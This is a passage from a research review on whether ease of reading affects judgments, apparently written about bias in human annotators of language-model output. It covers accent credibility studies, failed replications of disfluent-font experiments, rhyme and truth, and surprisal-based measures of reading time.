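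These paragraphs differed in much more than ease of reading. The effect on informativeness was more than twice the effect on clarity, which suggests that the models added content. Ratings on the 20 scales shifted by an average of 10.5 points when a model had only a number showing how much the writer agreed with a proposal, and by 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph without changing its length. Changes in wording and style can affect how readers see a writer even when the writer has supplied most of the content, but Röttger and colleagues did not isolate ease of reading as the cause.

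The researchers also found that readers' ratings of different qualities tended to be correlated. For example, paragraphs that seemed clearer also made their writers' opinions seem more extreme, with a correlation of 0.52. When they selected AI paragraphs that made the writer's position seem less extreme, those paragraphs also lost some of their advantage in perceived clarity, confidence and knowledge. A developer who tries to remove one impression from a model's prose may therefore weaken others that users like.

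Readers also judge whether a person wrote a text by how easy it is to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback partly corrected this mistake. Markowitz's participants made a similar mistake, rating GPT-4's simple summaries as more likely to be human-written than the scientists' own.

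*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that people judged authors more harshly when they learned that AI had written more of the text, partly because they doubted the author's expertise and effort. The effect was weaker for people who knew more about AI. In news, however, a review of 47 studies, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, found that labeling articles as AI-written mostly had no effect on credibility or had effects that depended on the circumstances.

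Annotators usually know that a model wrote both responses, so a general distrust of AI prose would not favour either one. They also have no human author whose education or effort they need to guess. But they could still choose a response because it seems to show more command of the subject, and the experiments on science summaries suggest that the harder-to-read response sometimes gives that impression.

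## Foreign accents, non-native wording and credibility

Rewriting a text to make it plainer usually changes its content a little, so researchers can't be sure which change readers responded to. Studies of foreign accents can avoid this problem, because two people can read the same sentence aloud and one may be harder to follow. If being easy to understand makes a claim more believable, people should believe the sentence less when they hear it in a foreign accent.

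### Speakers who only pass on a message

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) tested this prediction in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* Three native English speakers, three people with mild foreign accents and three with heavy ones recorded 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep". The analysis covered 28 American listeners, who each heard 15 statements in each kind of accent. They marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The marks averaged 7.59 cm from the "false" end for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones.

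A listener might doubt a foreign speaker for reasons unrelated to the effort of understanding the accent, such as a belief that foreigners are less honest or know less. Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to rule this out by having the experimenter tell listeners that she had supplied the statements and the speakers were only reading them aloud. Each listener also recorded five statements, supposedly for future participants, and learned only afterwards which were true. Listeners therefore had little reason to think that a speaker's background affected whether a statement was true.

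This design controls for listeners' beliefs about what the speaker knows, but not for dislike of the voice itself. Lev-Ari and Keysar thought such dislike unlikely, partly because listeners could not identify the speakers' native languages. But someone can dislike foreign accents in general without being able to identify them.

In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether people believe speech less when it is hard to understand, and asked them to rate how hard each speaker was to understand. The listeners now rated statements in a mild accent about as believable as those from native speakers (7.52 and 7.47), but still rated statements in a heavy accent lower (6.90). Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that people can discount the difficulty of understanding a mild accent but not a heavy one.

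However, mild and heavy accents had lowered ratings by nearly the same amount in the first experiment, so a correction large enough for one should almost have been enough for the other. Perhaps the first group had already partly corrected for the heavy accents, as Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest. With so few listeners and only three voices per accent, the difference could also be due to chance. Since the second group knew the hypothesis, some may have adjusted their answers to look unbiased.

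### Attempts to repeat the finding

In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, Souza and Markman (2013) tried to extend this finding but could not reproduce it. In their closest replication, 65 students at the University of Texas rated statements read by a native English speaker and by speakers with Korean and Brazilian accents. The ratings did not differ reliably. Another group confirmed that the accents were noticeable, but nobody rated how hard these recordings were to understand.

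Souza and Markman tested whether a reviewer's foreign accent affected estimates of a product's price. Sixty students read about products such as a camera, listened to a customer's review of each one and estimated its price. A separate group had rated the foreign reviewers harder to understand, at 3.54 on a seven-point scale of difficulty compared with 1.05 for native speakers. Students gave higher estimates after positive reviews than after negative ones, so they were paying attention, but the accent made no detectable difference to their estimates.

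The Texas researchers also played statements by a native speaker over background noise, which makes listening harder without suggesting anything about the speaker. Louder noise did not make the statements less believable to the 26 students who heard white noise or to the groups of 12 and 13 who heard a babble of voices. The babble groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect. Every statement had some noise, so the experiments never compared noisy speech with clear speech.

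The original effect was probably small. Lev-Ari and Keysar don't report how widely individual ratings varied. If the ratings varied as much as in the white-noise experiment, where the standard deviation was 2.85 on a scale from 0 to 10, the accents lowered perceived truth by only 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations.

In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024) used many more voices, 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreigners from 16 countries, so one unconvincing reader had less influence on the result. Each of the 60 Italian listeners heard only native or only foreign speakers, which gave them less reason to compare the two groups. They heard 40 statements, did arithmetic for five minutes, and then rated the same statements and 40 new ones from 1 to 6.

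New statements received an average truth rating of 3.58 in native accents and 3.50 in foreign ones, which was not a reliable difference. Repetition raised ratings by 0.59 points for native accents and 0.65 for foreign ones, although the researchers had reasoned that speech that is hard to process should weaken the illusory truth effect. But listeners rated the foreign speakers about as easy to understand as the native ones, so the experiment may not have varied listening effort much, even though the foreign recordings were about a quarter longer.

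The clearest failure to replicate concerns a much larger effect, which Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari reported in 2021. They had 220 British people listen to short stories in either a British or a Polish accent, then rate trivia statements in both accents from 0 (false) to 100 (true). People who had heard the British-accented stories rated British-accented statements 60 on average and Polish-accented ones 38. The gap was smaller, 58 to 44, among people who had heard the Polish-accented stories, apparently because practice had made the accent easier to understand.

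Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) published their plan in advance and repeated this experiment with the original recordings. They report in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* that all four averages fell between 53 and 55 among the 216 people analysed. The 22-point gap was already surprising because accents had shifted ratings by only about a twentieth of the scale in Lev-Ari and Keysar's experiment.

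FORRT's replication atlas records this attempt as failed, but Barlow and colleagues argue that it does not refute the fluency explanation. In the original experiment, people who had heard the Polish stories later wrote down 52 of 60 key words spoken by Poles, compared with 36 for the other group. In the replication, both groups wrote down about 50. If practice did not make the accent easier to understand, the fluency explanation would not predict that practice would make it more believable.

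That explains why practice had no effect, but not why the two accents were equally believable. The dictation test used only Polish speakers, so it could not show that they were as easy to understand as British speakers. Correct dictation also doesn't mean the speech was easy to process. In *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, which presented the original work, Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) noted that accented speech is harder to process even when people fully understand it.

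*The Philosophical Debate on Linguistic Bias*, a critical review by Peters, lists further experiments with Swiss, French-speaking and Dutch-speaking listeners that also found no loss of credibility. Foreign accents therefore seem to have at most a small, inconsistent effect on whether people believe a trivia statement.

### Effort, stereotypes and missed words

Even if a foreign accent reliably makes claims less credible, the cause may not be fluency. Listeners might apply a stereotype about foreigners, or miss part of the sentence and hesitate to call it true. Or they might understand every word but take the extra effort as a sign that the claim is doubtful. Only this last effect would support Premise 2.

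Missed words are the easiest of these to deal with. In *Credibility of Native and Non-Native Speakers of English Revisited*, Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017) let listeners mark statements they had not understood, then excluded those ratings. This doesn't catch listeners who hear "can't" as "can" without noticing. Annotators, however, have good reason to mark down a response they cannot understand.

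Stereotypes are harder to exclude, and their effects on how people see a speaker can be large. Peters describes a meta-analysis of 20 studies by Fuertes and colleagues in which speakers with standard accents got better ratings than speakers with foreign or minority accents (d = 0.82). The meta-analysis did not correct for publication bias, but the estimate is several times as large as the effect on perceived truth in Lev-Ari and Keysar's experiment. People may therefore think less of a speaker without doubting what the speaker says. In Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, for example, a separate group rated the 40 speakers and gave the foreigners lower ratings on 8 of 11 traits, including competence and honesty, but those ratings did not help to explain how true the statements seemed.

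Beliefs about foreigners can also make a statement more credible. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read equally easy statements attributed to either a native or a foreign speaker, and trusted the foreigner's statements more. One explanation is that they expected a foreigner to know things they did not. If such beliefs raise ratings while the effort of understanding an accent lowers them, the two effects could cancel out, so experiments that find no effect of accent do not rule out an effect of effort.

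What listeners believe about a speaker can even change how much they understand. In a study by Donald Rubin that Peters discusses, American students listened to the same recorded lecture by a native English speaker while looking at a photograph of either a white or an Asian face. Students who saw the Asian face tended to report a foreign accent, and they understood less of the lecture. Peters points out that the mismatch between face and voice may have caused this, because in a later study Chinese-accented English was easier to understand when paired with an Asian face.

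### Non-native grammar and dialect in writing

Unusual grammar raises the same problem in writing. It can slow readers down, obscure the meaning, or suggest that the writer is foreign. It can also make the writer seem careless, which matters when readers are judging the quality of research.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) tried to hold content constant in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*. They had four research abstracts translated into Chinese and back into English, then edited them so that the science was the same but the grammar was noticeably non-standard. One edited abstract referred to "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract without knowing anything about its authors.

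In the planned analysis, the odds of a higher rating were about a quarter as high for abstracts in non-standard English as for those in standard English (p = 0.048). But only 53 of the 102 respondents rated any abstracts that the researchers could analyse, and only 37 rated all four. Among those 37, the difference was smaller and not significant. Because of a survey error, only two of the abstracts appeared in both standard and non-standard English, and only one of those two got clearly lower ratings in non-standard English.

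Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results inconclusive. They did not test whether readers understood both versions equally well, and they deliberately made the English worse than most non-native scholars' writing they had read. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that non-standard grammar lowers perceived quality, and it cannot show whether reading effort is the reason.

*Studying the effects of non-nativeness in a business communication context* (Van Meurs, Hendriks and Planken, 2012) reports no such effect for a persuasive text, a petition to legalise free downloading. One version contained real errors by Dutch writers, such as "aspect to" for "expect to", and the other had none. The 133 readers were native speakers of English or German. The errors made no detectable difference to how attractive or clear these readers found the text, how competent or trustworthy they found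 the writer, or whether they intended to sign. However, the errors did not prevent readers from understanding the petition, and an annotator choosing between two answers might be stricter than someone deciding whether to support a cause.

The most direct evidence on dialect comes from reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared how these models score texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The scores moderately favored the mainstream texts, and they matched human preferences less well for texts in African American Language. The models may have learned this pattern from annotators' choices or from the text used to train the underlying language models. The poorer match with human preferences suggests that the models were not simply reproducing people's judgments.

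### Differences between readers

How easy a text is to read depends on the reader. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl had to edit Lev-Ari and Keysar's statements before using them with non-native listeners. Three Czech speakers of English marked the words and constructions they found difficult, and the researchers changed "falcon" to "eagle", converted gallons to litres and replaced five statements entirely. Many native speakers would barely have noticed these difficulties.

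A shared first language can also make an accent easier to understand. *Interlanguage Speech Credibility Benefit*, a thesis on Czech and American listeners, builds on earlier findings that non-native listeners can have an advantage in understanding non-native speech. It predicts that Czechs will therefore find Czech speakers of English at least as credible as native speakers. Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž (2016) tested for such a benefit and found no evidence of it. Non-native listeners tended to trust native speakers more, whether or not they shared a first language with the foreign speakers. Native listeners showed no such preference, but they tended to find accented statements more credible when the statements were easier to understand.

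Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl found similar but less clear results with 121 listeners, most of them Czech. Overall, the listeners believed native speakers more than non-native ones. But when the researchers separated the speakers by origin, British speakers were reliably more credible than Czechs and Americans were not. The Czech listeners also believed Czech speakers no more than other non-native speakers with similarly strong accents. All of the listeners were studying English at university, so they may have trusted the accents their courses had taught them to imitate. If so, what they had learned about an accent affected their judgments more than how easy it was to process.

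Readers' preferences can also depend on the conventions of their country. Van Meurs and colleagues describe a study of 344 business customers in Britain and the Netherlands who read newsletters in different styles. The Dutch customers found a concise, Dutch-style newsletter more attractive than the British customers did, though the two groups differed on few other measures. In another study, 35 British financial analysts compared introductions to company reports and preferred the one that followed British conventions. The versions differed in content as well as style, so this was not purely a preference for familiar wording.

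These differences complicate Premise 1. A base model gives a sentence one probability in a given context, but that sentence can be easy for one annotator and hard for another. "The deal fell through" is ordinary English and probably predictable to a base model. A learner who knows "fall" and "through" but not the idiom may find "The deal failed" much easier.

Such differences would also make any bias towards typical text less uniform. Suppose that 60% of annotators find conventional idiomatic prose easier and choose it in 56% of evenly matched pairs, while the other 40% find it slightly harder and choose it in 48%. Together they choose it in 52.8% of pairs (0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 48). Anyone who looked only at the total would underestimate the effect of ease on the majority and miss that the rest slightly favoured the other text.

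## Hard-to-read text and the replication record

Psychologists who want to vary only how easy a text is to read have often changed its appearance, because a font, unlike a foreign accent, usually reveals little about the person using it. Some wanted to know whether readers think less of a text when the print is hard to read. Others had the more hopeful idea that people who struggle with the print think harder about the content. If that is right, annotators would examine the harder-to-read of two responses more carefully, which might protect them from being swayed by ease of reading.

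### The font experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, from 2005, consists of three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

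In 2007, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton students. Half read it in a normal font and solved 1.90 problems on average, while the other half read it in a hard-to-read font and solved 2.45 (p = 0.03). The researchers thought the students had misattributed the effort of reading to the difficulty of the problems, and had therefore thought about them more carefully.

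Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, including 13 of their own. The 3,657 people who read a normal font averaged 1.43 correct answers, and the 3,710 who read a hard-to-read font averaged 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, so any benefit is probably less than a tenth of the 0.55 found in the original experiment. About 70% of these people took part in one online experiment, but Meyer and colleagues still found no effect when they gave all 17 experiments equal weight.

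The original result came almost entirely from one problem. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The answer is 5 minutes, not 100.) With the hard font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 with the normal font. The normal-font score is oddly low, since half of another 300 Princeton students solved the same problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the normal-font group had done as well as those students, the p-value would have been 0.36.

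Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a more dramatic result from the original experiment, in which 65% of students with the hard font solved all three problems, compared with 10% of those with the normal font. This gap has the same cause. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved the widget problem, so at most 20% of them could have solved all three.

Alter, Oppenheimer and a colleague later suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only people of high ability, because others would not find the answer however long they thought. This is reasonable, since many people fail these problems even after a hint that the obvious answer is wrong. Meyer and colleagues therefore looked separately at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems with such hints. Before the hints, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard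 one. The results of the 17 experiments also varied no more than chance would produce, so there is little reason to look for conditions under which the font works.

The hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53. They may have needed the extra time just to read the words. Pupils tend to widen during mental effort, but in one related experiment, a hard-to-read font did not have this effect.

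Hard fonts have done little better with other reasoning tasks. Alter and colleagues also reported a benefit for syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication of this result and four failures, and Collins adds that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found no benefit. In another experiment, people asked about the animals Moses took on the Ark were more likely to notice that it should have been Noah when the font was hard to read. Two members of Meyer's team could not reproduce this. They did reproduce an effect of fonts on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they worded the question differently.

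People still repeat the original claim. Collins found it in a recent *Harvard Business Review* article, which recommended hard-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools to help people catch errors. By November 2025, the original paper had 1,442 citations, while the two main replication papers had 349 and 139. A company that followed the article's advice with its annotators would probably slow them down a little without improving their judgments.

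### Learning and memory

Hard-to-read fonts seemed more promising as an aid to memory, and in 2015 Meyer and colleagues thought the evidence, on balance, supported that effect. Beege and colleagues (2025) trace this research to Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, who reported in 2011 that such fonts improved learning among university and high-school students.

Their laboratory experiment had only 27 participants. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) included a similar test with 59 students, who had two minutes to learn the characteristics of three uncommon birds. When tested 15 minutes later, both groups averaged 55% correct. That delay may be too short, because some researchers have found clearer benefits after longer ones.

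Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, combined the available experiments and found an average effect on learning of almost zero (d = 0.01). Other researchers have since pointed out errors and inconsistencies in how the meta-analysis coded studies and calculated effects, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Hard-to-read text could still help some learners even if its average effect is zero. In 2016, Lehmann and colleagues reported that people with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, learned more than others from a hard-to-read text but not from an easy one. They analysed only 47 people, which gave them about a 45% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they reported. In 2023, other researchers repeated the experiment with 96 people and a preregistered plan. They found no effect of the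 font, and no sign that its effect depended on working memory.

Some designers went further and made a font for the purpose, Sans Forgetica, which has back-slanting letters with gaps in them. According to the news site Refractor, its makers tested about 400 students, who remembered 57% of what they read in Sans Forgetica and 50% in Arial. But *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* (2020) reports experiments in which the font did not improve recall or recognition. In a separate set of experiments, people found the font harder to read than Arial but remembered no more, and sometimes less. Geller and Peterson's *Is This Going to Be on the Test?* reports that the font's effect depends on whether people expect a test, which may explain some of the disagreement.

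### Framing and empty profundity

Korn and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a hard-to-read font makes people less sensitive to framing. In the standard problem, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble in response to a deadly disease. They choose the sure outcome more often when the options are stated as lives saved than when they are stated as deaths, although the numbers are equivalent. People who read more carefully should notice the equivalence and be less affected by the wording.

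The font had no reliable effect among 158 students in the laboratory or 271 people online. Korn and colleagues then registered a prediction and tested 732 people. With the easy font, 68% chose the sure outcome when the problem described lives saved and 36% when it described deaths, a gap of 32 percentage points. With the hard font, the figures were 62% and 42%, a gap of 20 points. The one-sided p-value for the difference between these gaps was 0.044, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. A one-sided test is easier to defend here than in Oppenheimer's experiments because Korn and colleagues predicted the direction in advance.

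When Korn and colleagues pooled all three experiments, the font again made no reliable difference. But in the second experiment, where they had warned people that the text might be hard to read, the hard font went with a larger framing gap. The warning might have led people to discount the difficulty, although that would better explain why the hard font didn't help than why the gap was larger. They had not planned this comparison, so it is only a suggestion for further research.

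In *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023) showed people computer-generated statements that were grammatical and sounded impressive but had no meaning. People rated how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable each one was. Half the statements were in Calibri, a plain font, and half were in Vladimir Script, an ornate font that imitates handwriting. The table shows the average of the four ratings.

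| Material | People | Plain font | Script font | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty statements | 135 | 4.84 | 4.66 | 0.29 |
| Paragraphs of computer-generated postmodernist prose | 141 | 5.11 | 4.92 | 0.44 |
| Empty statements, repeated | 250 | 3.65 | 3.48 | 0.27 |
| Empty statements and real inspirational quotes | 185 | 4.59 | 4.49 | 0.11 |

The difference was statistically significant in the first three experiments but not in the fourth (p = 0.13). The reported values of d make the effect look larger than it would be for a single judgment, since dividing the differences by the spread of the ratings gives only about 0.06 to 0.14. At 0.1, the plain font would get the higher rating in about 53% of random pairings. Some of the difference could simply reflect how easy the text was to read, because one of the four questions asked how understandable the statement was.

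### Thinking harder and judging more favourably

Tracy and colleagues suggest that the script font made people think more critically. People spent longer on statements in that font, so they weren't skipping them. But they may also have rated those statements lower because people think better of whatever is easier to read.

If difficulty improves thinking, a hard font should lower ratings of nonsense more than ratings of sensible quotes, whereas if ease improves evaluation, it should lower both. In the fourth experiment, the font's effect did not differ detectably between nonsense and sensible quotes, so the result does not support the claim that difficulty improves thinking. It is not good evidence that ease improves evaluation either, because the font's overall effect was not significant.

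Tracy and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they took reading time into account. People who spent longer on a statement rated nonsense lower in both fonts, but they rated real quotes lower only in the plain font. The researchers see this as evidence that the script font encouraged critical thinking. However, people chose how long to read, and someone who already doubts a statement may spend longer on it.

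Premise 2 requires only that ease improves evaluation. Someone can think less of a faintly printed essay without reasoning about it more carefully, so the failure of the Cognitive Reflection Test experiment does not refute the premise. The failure matters more for Premise 3, because it removes one reason to expect that annotators would correct for differences in ease. They may spend a little longer on a difficult response without judging it more accurately.

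### Print contrast and truth

Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list print contrast, handwriting, fonts, sound quality and familiar accents among the many things that can make text easier to process. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, wrote that researchers had found comparable effects on many kinds of judgment whichever of these variables they changed. Later tests have given less consistent results.

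The standard experiment on whether easily visible print makes statements seem true is in Reber and Schwarz (1999), *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in easily visible colours such as blue or red and others in less visible colours such as yellow or light blue. Students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the less visible ones at about chance level. The experiment involved no repetition, and the colour of the print was not evidence of whether a statement was true.

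Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments on print contrast, one of them preregistered. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so higher contrast did make reading easier. But they did not judge those statements truer, even when a clear statement came unexpectedly after several faint ones. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

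This is a more serious problem for Premise 2 than the failed experiments on reasoning are, because it concerns a judgment that annotators make. However, the two experiments do not rule out a small effect. They are also compatible with Unkelbach's reversal experiments, since people might use contrast after training even if they normally ignore it.

### Names that are hard to pronounce

In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, people rated invented food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce, apparently because the additives seemed less familiar. In another experiment, people thought amusement-park rides with hard-to-pronounce names would be more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting and adventurous.

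Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, found that the link between hard-to-pronounce names and perceived harm depended strongly on the choice of names, and disappeared with newly constructed ones. A name can seem harmful for many reasons, such as resembling the name of a poison, and in a short list the harmful-sounding names may also happen to be the ones that are hard to pronounce.

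Testing more people does not solve this problem. Suppose an experiment uses k easy names and k hard ones, and the names differ in how harmful they seem, with standard deviation s, for reasons unrelated to pronunciation. Even if the researcher could test everyone in the world, the difference between the two averages would still have a standard error of:

s × √(2/k)

If s is 0.5 points, the standard error is about 0.32 points with five names of each kind and 0.1 with fifty. With only five, a few unusual names could produce an apparent effect of several tenths of a point, however many people rate them. Oppenheimer's experiment with a single dissertation abstract has the same limitation. A test of fluency in annotation would need many prompts and pairs of responses as well as many annotators.

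### Rhyme and truth

Rhyme is a property of the wording, so it is closer to prose style than font or colour is. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) used aphorisms that participants did not know, so familiarity did not favour the rhyming versions. Participants judged "Woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "Woes unite enemies", and they also judged the rhyming versions more accurate in other pairs.

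People found the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally easy to understand. If ease of processing made the rhymes more convincing, it was probably because their sound, rather than their meaning, was easier to process. Or people may have found the rhymes more beautiful and let that influence their judgment. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that form can affect perceived truth than that ease was the cause.

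In a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same researchers found that rhyme had a smaller advantage when they cautioned people to separate an aphorism's form from its content. Annotators told to check accuracy may therefore be less susceptible, at least to features as noticeable as rhyme.

Few researchers have tested the effect since. In 2013, Filkuková and Klempe found that people thought rhyming advertising slogans were more persuasive and trustworthy than versions that did not rhyme. But people who answered questions about the content of the slogans did not find the rhyming ones significantly more credible. A slogan can be persuasive because it is catchy, so the study only partly supports an effect on perceived truth.

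### The results side by side

The table compares these findings with those on repetition, wording and accent. Repetition has by far the strongest support. Most of the weak results come from changes to fonts, colours or sounds, so they provide little evidence about conceptual fluency, but they do make it unsafe to assume that different kinds of ease have the same effect.

| What changed | Outcome | Original result | Best later evidence | Verdict |
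|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard font | Cognitive Reflection Test | 2.45 correct of 3, against 1.90 with a normal font | 1.42 against 1.43 in 17 pooled experiments (Meyer and colleagues) | Did not replicate |
| Hard font | Syllogisms | Better reasoning | One success and several failures, including Many Labs 2 | Probably no benefit |
| Hard font | Learning | Better recall | Average d of 0.01 (Xie and colleagues) | No general benefit |
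| Sans Forgetica | Memory | 57% recall, against 50% with Arial | Mostly no benefit | No general benefit |
| Hard font | Framing | No reliable effect in two experiments | Smaller framing gap in a third, but no effect when pooled (Korn and colleagues) | Weak and uncertain |
| Script font | Ratings of empty statements | Slightly lower in three experiments | Not significant in a fourth (Tracy and colleagues) | Small, cause unclear |
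| Print contrast | Truth | Clear print judged true more often | No effect in two experiments (Aktepe and Heck) | Doubtful |
| Hard-to-pronounce names | Risk | Additives seemed more harmful | No effect with new names (Bahník and Vranka) | Depends on the names |
| Rhyme | Truth | Rhyming aphorisms seemed more accurate | Mixed results with advertising slogans | Plausible but little tested |
| Repetition | Truth | Repeated claims seemed truer | Average g of 0.37 (Ye and colleagues) | Reliable |
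| Plain wording | Writer's intelligence | Higher ratings for simpler text | Slightly lower ratings in Markowitz's experiments | Uncertain |
| Foreign accent | Truth | Slightly lower ratings | Mostly no reliable effect | Small at most |

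## Measuring reading difficulty with language-model surprisal

Premise 1 is about a text's wording, whereas fonts, accents and print contrast mostly change how easily people take in its form. The premise is that text is easier to read when a base model gives it a high probability. Psycholinguists have tested a similar idea for years by comparing language models' probabilities with the time people spend on each word.

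### Surprisal and mental effort

Measured in bits, the surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

where the context is everything that comes before the word. Suppose a model reads "She spread butter on the" and gives the ending "toast" a probability of 0.5 and the ending "crackers" a probability of 0.01. "Toast" then has a surprisal of 1 bit and "crackers" 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The surprisals of all the words in a text add up to the surprisal of the whole text, so average surprisal is average log-probability with the sign reversed.

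Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the effort of reading a word depends on the total probability of the sentence structures that the word rules out. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same measure by a more general route. He assumed that readers hold many interpretations of an unfinished sentence at once, some more probable than others, and that effort is the size of the change when a new word arrives. He measured that change as

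D = Σ new(T) × log₂[new(T) / old(T)]

where old(T) and new(T) are the probabilities of an interpretation T before and after the word. Take a sentence that begins "The girl found the lamb". Most readers expect that she came across an animal, but the next word could be "remained", as in "The girl found the lamb remained calm." Suppose that all the interpretations in which "remained" comes next have a total probability of 1/16. When the word arrives, the reader drops every other interpretation, and each one that is left becomes 16 times as probable. The logarithm of 16 is 4, so D is 4 bits, which is exactly the surprisal of "remained".

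According to this account, called surprisal theory, a word's grammar, its rarity and the fact it reports affect reading effort only through the word's probability. If that were right, and if a base model's probabilities matched the reader's, Premise 1 would follow almost automatically.

### How many milliseconds per bit?

Researchers usually test the theory in one of two ways. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, people read normally while a camera records how long they look at each word. Researchers then try to predict these times from word length and frequency, and check whether adding surprisal improves the predictions. They usually also include the surprisal of the previous word or two, because readers often slow down just after a difficult word.

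People read the same word faster when its context makes it more predictable. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, cite experiments in which people read "play" faster after "The children went outside to" than after "My brother came inside to". More than 90% of people asked to continue the sentence about the children write "play".

Smith and Levy wanted to know the shape of this relationship. If readers simply guessed the next word and lost time whenever they guessed wrong, the average reading time would be

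time = baseline + (1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess

Smith and Levy found that reading time followed the logarithm of a word's probability, from words that were almost certain to words with a probability of about one in a million. This fits surprisal theory, in which a word with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits less surprisal than one with a probability of 0.01% and should therefore take less time to read. If readers saved time only by guessing the next word correctly, these two words would take almost equally long, because readers would hardly ever guess either.

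This result matters for Premise 1 because a writer who chooses an unusual phrase often replaces an already improbable word with an even less probable one. If readers merely guessed the next word, such choices would barely change reading time. The logarithmic relationship also justifies using average log-probability as a measure of difficulty, since the extra time for a whole text would be proportional to its total surprisal.

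Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used eye-tracking records of people reading the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in languages from five families, including Korean, Finnish and Hebrew. Adding surprisal from a multilingual model improved predictions of reading time in every language. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to the time people first spent looking at a word, and up to 2 milliseconds to the time on the next word. Smith and Levy had estimated 3.75 milliseconds per bit for English. A straight line predicted reading time from surprisal as well as a flexible curve did.

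Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest English analysis, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, which combined six datasets with more than 2.2 million observations. A logarithmic relationship again fitted best overall. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) had instead found, in two experiments and a meta-analysis, that reading time fell linearly as a word's probability rose. They estimated probabilities by asking people to complete sentences, a method that cannot measure low probabilities accurately without very many participants. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data with probabilities from the language model GPT-2, the logarithmic relationship fitted better. The evidence now favours the logarithm, though the curve looks slightly different in some datasets and models.

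At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, "crackers" would take 11 to 23 milliseconds longer to read than "toast". *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) reports that Chinese readers' first look at a word lasted 221 to 249 milliseconds on average, depending on the dataset. A word that is fifty times less probable may therefore take only 5% to 10% longer to read.

### Where the model and the reader differ

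Within families of modern language models, those that predict text better tend to predict reading times worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. In every family the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse than the one before. Shain and colleagues likewise found that the smallest version of GPT-2 did better than GPT-3, which has more than 1,000 times as many parameters.

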